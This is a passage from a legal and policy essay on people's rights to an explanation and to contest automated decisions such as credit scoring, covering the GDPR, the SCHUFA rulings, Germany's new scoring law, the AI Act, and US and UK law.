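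To make a challenge less likely to become a ritual, an institution could publish the decisions its system would have made in realistic cases, including the most awkward ones, and answer the main objections in writing. Someone outside the project should also be able to delay the launch. In July, when there was still time to act, Ofqual could have published the case of an outstanding student at a school with no previous A*s.

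Another worry is that public challenges will drive out useful models. The Office for Statistics Regulation feared that public bodies would avoid statistical models after 2020, and quoted the education secretary's promise to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" the following year. Teachers' judgements also contain values, which nobody can inspect in a technical report. Any challenge to a system should therefore compare it with its likely replacement.

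### Why should a private lender answer to the public?

The procedures above mostly concern governments, which act in the public's name. A private lender might reasonably ask why strangers should have a say in its threshold, since it risks its own money and applicants it refuses can try another lender.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* replies that some companies hold power that people experience as public. Social media platforms decide whose speech reaches an audience, and AI developers write rules that affect what people around the world can ask and learn. Such companies sometimes create their own appeals procedures, like Meta's Oversight Board. These can make a company's use of its power fairer, but they don't justify its having so much power. The article therefore calls for binding public limits on these companies' rules, and for ways for the people affected to help shape them.

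One small lender has far less power than this. The argument applies much better to such a lender if most lenders buy their scores from the same company, because when one refuses a person, the others may refuse her too.

Governments already set some standards for private decisions. Mulligan and Bamberger describe American rules, in force in 2019, for credit scoring systems that take age into account. A lender had to develop such a system from data on real applicants and recheck it periodically. But the rules measured creditworthiness by the lender's "legitimate business interests", such as reducing bad debts. The toy lender could meet that standard while counting its applicants' losses as zero. The 1978 American guidelines on hiring tests go further. If two tests serve an employer's purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one that does less harm to the chances of legally protected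 groups.

A similar rule for lending would make the toy lender look for a fairer model, but it wouldn't move the threshold. The lender loses money on every group of borrowers who score below 0.80, so lending at 0.71 doesn't serve its purpose equally well. If the public wants those borrowers to have loans, taxpayers should arguably share the cost, for example by guaranteeing part of each loan. That is a good objection to ordering one lender to absorb the losses, but a poor one to making it publish its threshold and the figures behind it. Publishing them would cost the lender very little and would let legislators work out what such a guarantee would cost.

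## What does the law give people, an explanation or a challenge?

Most laws on automated decisions give people some information and some way to dispute the result. They differ in who qualifies, what the institution must disclose and what a person can dispute. Hardly any would let a refused borrower dispute the 0.80 threshold itself.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

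Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are made solely by automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, Article 22 still applies if a human reviewer approves every score without scrutiny. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to get a human to intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

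In the GDPR, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, not in Article 22(3). Recital 71 is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but isn't binding by itself. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a widely read 2016 paper that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They held that Article 15 promised only an account of how a system works in general, not an account of a particular decision after it was made. They also pointed out that legislators had considered putting explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information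 is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision.

On the narrow reading, the toy lender could tell its applicant that it scores people on income and missed payments, but on the broad reading it would have to tell her something about her own score of 0.78.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled much of this dispute. In its first case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to.

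The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, when they thought the law did not require one.

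A company that claims trade secrecy must now submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. That May, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

The court treated explanation as a means to challenge a decision, since a person needs it to use her rights under Article 22(3). But the right to contest includes no standard for judging her objection. Our applicant could learn that the lender counted a missed payment and that an income of $34,000 would have been enough. The ruling does not entitle her to know why the lender set its threshold at 0.80, and a lender that listened to her objection and kept the threshold would probably have complied.

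### When must a credit bureau explain its score?

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied both rulings to SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case. SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it gave companies over the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and SCHUFA didn't explain why in the letter. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that affected his score most and to explain how informative the score was.

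The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent this case and three similar ones back to Dresden. It held that a person has a right to this explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with him. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it gives only to the person concerned. If that is true, nobody has used it against him and he has no right under the GDPR to have it explained.

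The ruling also helps people who have been refused. An applicant can't see how a company made its decision, so she will struggle to prove that the score decided her case. The court therefore accepted a presumption that the score was the main cause if SCHUFA sent it to the company around the time the company turned her down. SCHUFA then has to cast doubt on that. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof.

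Once the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as scores that vary tenfold. It cannot refuse by making a general claim of trade secrecy.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get a proper explanation only after the damage is done. Hubrig argues that citizens should be able to question a scoring system before it excludes them. The objection is strong for people planning ahead. Someone who hopes to apply for a mortgage next year needs to know now whether closing an old credit card would hurt her chances, and Vredenburgh's interest in agency covers this kind of planning.

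### A law about the criteria

The German parliament had already passed a law that partly answers Hubrig. That law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), adds a Section 37a on scoring to the Federal Data Protection Act. The section has been in force since 20 November 2026. It covers scores that companies use to decide about contracts, as well as credit bureaus' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay.

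On request, whoever produces the score must disclose:

- the personal data and criteria used
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence the score most
- how informative the particular score is
- the scores produced and who received them

The wording does not require the person to have been refused first. The third item also goes beyond the GDPR, since the Federal Court of Justice had just held that Article 15 gives people no right to learn how informative a score is. A person can contest a decision based on the score, give her point of view and have a human decide.

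Unlike most laws on automated decisions, Section 37a also limits which data a score can be based on. It prohibits using a person's age, sex, name or address, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Other data are allowed only if a recognized statistical method shows that they matter for the prediction.

Credit bureaus also face limits on which unpaid debts they may include in a score. One ground for including a debt requires that the debtor was sent at least two written reminders, was warned that the debt might be reported, and did not dispute it. Someone who disputes a debt can therefore keep it out of her score without knowing anything about the model, unless another ground applies, such as a court judgment.

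The dispute over which data to ban was about values, and it took place in parliament. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected in February to the outright ban on address data, but the ban remained.

In March 2026 SCHUFA began moving to a new credit score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between then and May. Some people wanted an explanation for a sudden drop in their score. Others understood the criteria but thought it absurd to lose points for switching to a cheaper bank account or for never having needed a credit card. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. vzbv selected striking cases, so the report can't show how common such objections are.

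Section 37a would help only some of these people. The ban on address data supports the objection about the flat, although SCHUFA might argue that how long someone has lived there is a different kind of data. The objection about credit cards is harder to support, because the criterion passes the statistical test if people who have held a card for fifteen years repay more reliably, however unfair it seems to someone who avoids debt. A 22-year-old complained that the score penalized him for being young. SCHUFA may no longer use his age, but a short credit history can largely reveal it.

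The same law gives loan applicants separate rights against the lender. If the credit check for an ordinary consumer loan uses automated processing, the applicant can demand human intervention, a clear explanation of the check, a chance to state her view and a review of the decision. These rights are wider than those in Article 22 because they apply even when the software doesn't decide alone. A lender that refuses her must tell her about her right to human review and how to contest the refusal. The rights come from an EU directive, and Parlament Österreich gives 20 November 2026 as the starting date for all national rules that implement it.

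Germany also lets consumer associations enforce the scoring rules in court. An association could sue to stop a bureau from using banned data about anyone, so people wouldn't have to challenge their scores one by one. It couldn't use this route to challenge a lawful criterion or a lender's threshold.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

Enforcement under the GDPR has mostly concerned the process too. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law. Uber's software had suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

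According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had broken the law by making prohibited automated decisions and by telling drivers too little about them. The authority's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine.

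The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. It concerned events between 2018 and 2022, so some drivers waited eight years for the finding. None of the breaches concerns the minimum rating itself. If Uber has a person properly check each case against the same minimum, drivers get a safeguard against mistakes but still have no say in whether they should lose their income over a low average.

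### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 does little for someone whose case a human really decided with the help of software. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these people. It lets a person ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A European defendant in Eric Loomis's position could probably use this right, even though a judge passed the sentence.

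Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the explanation, and it gives people no right to contest anything. Another article lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a regulator. A complaint can challenge a whole system, but only for breaking one of the Act's rules.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, the biomedical ethicist Peter Douglas (2025) doubts that companies can keep such promises with complex models, because post hoc explanations only approximate what the model did. That doubt doesn't apply to explaining a lender's target, its threshold or the part a loan officer played. Douglas would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models.

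Under the original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, without rewording Article 86. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before those duties apply may therefore have to argue over whether the system legally counts as high-risk yet. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, so that a company could automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it. In October 2026 Rijo still described Article 22's original restriction as the law.

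### Reasons without review in the United States

American credit law began requiring lenders to give reasons much earlier, in 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, partly to expose discrimination. A lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, not just a statement that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

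But the official commentary on the rules doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Our applicant's letter could therefore list "income" and "missed payments" and omit the 0.04, the 0.78 and the 0.80. If a model used 500 facts about her, the letter could leave out nearly all of them.

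The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit file, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. This would help if the missed payment was someone else's. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider her application or have a person look at it. So American borrowers get reasons and a way to correct their records, but no general right to contest the decision.

Some states are going further. Companies must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Colorado has passed an Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act and in October 2026 was still drafting rules to implement it. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the 6 October interim draft of those rules. Thornhill objects that naming a category such as "employment information"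 gives a rejected job applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer wanted twelve months of relevant experience and its records showed four, an applicant who knew this could dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred from her experience. Thornhill also asks for reviewers who can change the outcome and for records of what they considered. These are proposals, and even if the state adopted them all, an applicant might still have no way to argue that twelve months is too much to ask.

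### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK has made it easier for companies to automate decisions while keeping people's right to challenge them. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though restrictions remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. Companies must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

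A British borrower therefore has weaker grounds than an EU borrower for objecting to being judged by software at all, but much the same grounds for objecting to a particular refusal. Neither text specifies what the company should do if a borrower accepts the facts behind a decision but objects to the rule the company applied.

| Law | Who has the right | What the institution must disclose | What the person can dispute | Can she challenge the criterion or threshold? |
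|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People whom a solely automated decision significantly affects | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The decision, in most cases | No express right |
| Germany, Section 37a | People whom companies score for contracts or credit bureaus score | Data, criteria, main weights, how informative the score is, recipients | A decision based on the score | Criteria: yes, if banned or not predictive. Threshold: no |
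| Germany, consumer loan rules | Loan applicants whose credit check includes automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | The credit check and the refusal | No express right |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by decisions that use listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing under Article 86 itself | No |
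| US federal credit law | Refused credit applicants | The principal reasons | Errors in the credit file | Only through discrimination law |
| Colorado | People with adverse outcomes from covered systems | Details still in draft in October 2026 | Inaccurate data, and the outcome through reconsideration | Unsettled |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | People subject to significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | The decision | No express right |

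### What a right to contest could contain

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban make the fullest legal case for a right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They observe that American proposals for regulating AI rely mostly on controls over whole systems, and argue that individuals should also be able to contest decisions about themselves. They base their argument on the American tradition of due process, under which the government must give people notice and a hearing before taking something important from them. They would extend the idea to private companies.

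Kaminski and Urban sort existing procedures by two questions. The first is whether the law sets exact steps or a looser standard. American copyright law sets exact steps. A platform that removes a video after a complaint must restore it within a set time if the uploader objects and the complainant doesn't sue. Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets a looser standard, which lets each company largely design its own process.

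The other question is whether the law also gives people substantive rights, meaning grounds on which they are entitled to win. American credit card law does, by listing the billing errors that a cardholder can dispute, including charges for goods that never arrived. Europe's right to be forgotten is also substantive, but it sets a standard that requires a search engine to weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in finding a page about her.

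This second question matters most to someone who objects to a rule. A purely procedural right entitles our applicant only to a reply. To win, she would need a substantive rule, such as one requiring lenders to ignore payments missed during a hospital stay, or a substantive standard, such as a duty to weigh borrowers' losses against lenders'. Without either, a right to contest could create its own version of the transparency fallacy, because people could file objections that nobody has any legal reason to accept.

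A substantive duty to weigh losses would let courts or regulators second-guess thousands of business decisions, and lenders couldn't easily predict the results. Exact rules are more predictable but cover only the problems legislators anticipated. For example, Germany's ban on address data is easy to enforce but doesn't cover credit card history.

### Where an objection to the rule can be heard

Discrimination law is the main area of law where a private company may have to defend a criterion or threshold. Many legal systems prohibit a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage unless the institution can justify the rule. Europeans usually call this indirect discrimination, and Americans call it disparate impact.

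Suppose the toy lender's 0.80 threshold approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 42 of every 100 women, so women's approval rate is 70 percent of men's. Lowering the threshold to 0.71 would approve 75 men and 63 women, raising the ratio to 84 percent. American agencies that enforce employment law treat a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. Lending law has no fixed ratio, but a gap of this size could be the start of a case. The lender would then have to give reasons for choosing 0.80, which none of the explanation rights above clearly requires.

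A disparate-impact claim is possible only if the harm follows a protected characteristic and someone has figures for the whole group, which an individual applicant rarely does. These claims have also become less secure in the United States. The Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove such claims from its credit rules.

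Europe is moving the other way on consumer loans. Germany's new law forbids loan conditions that disadvantage people on grounds such as sex, disability or age, but allows differences justified by objective criteria. The 22-year-old could argue that a lender that relies on long credit histories disadvantages the young. The lender would reply that credit history predicts repayment. A court would then have to decide whether accurate prediction is enough to justify the disadvantage, a question the statistical test in Section 37a does not address.

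Disability law might help the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, businesses that serve the public must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If her hospital stay arose from a long-term disability, she could ask a British lender, as an adjustment, to disregard the missed payment. An applicant who was in hospital for two weeks with a broken leg would have no such claim, though her moral complaint would be much the same.

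People can also challenge public bodies through judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official policy is lawful. The courts normally leave questions of value to the government and step in only if a policy is irrational. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v. Johnson* (2020), four working mothers challenged a Universal Credit rule that counted two paydays in one month as a doubled income. The government defended this simple rule, which software could apply without staff, but the English Court of Appeal found the government's refusal to fix the problem irrational. Later that year the government changed the regulations so that officials could move a payment into another month.

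The women did not need a better explanation, since they knew how the calculation worked. They won because the court had a standard for rejecting the rule. That standard is very hard for challengers to meet, and a threshold that is merely harsh would pass.

A court can also find fault with how a public body decided to use a system. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force's use of facial recognition, partly because the force had never done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. British public bodies have a duty to consider equality, and the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the force from that duty. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. But a force that investigated carefully and then used the same software might satisfy the duty.

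*Proportionality* is the test that comes closest to judging the values themselves. If a government interferes with a protected right, a court asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure serves it, whether a less harmful measure would work as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. If the benefits agency that flags anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of having been overpaid also stopped their payments immediately, a court could ask why it didn't request payslips first, and whether the fraud it catches justifies cutting off people who were paid correctly. The Hague court applied this test to SyRI, whereas Robodebt failed because officials had no legal basis for the debts.

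Courts still tend to defer to governments on spending and social policy, so a judge is more likely to require the payslips than to replace 30 percent with 50. Private lenders are harder to challenge, because human rights law and judicial review mainly apply to public bodies. If our applicant has no discrimination claim and the lender follows the rules on data and on giving reasons, she cannot challenge the 0.80 in court. She would have to take her objection to the legislature, as the people who wanted address data removed from credit scores did.
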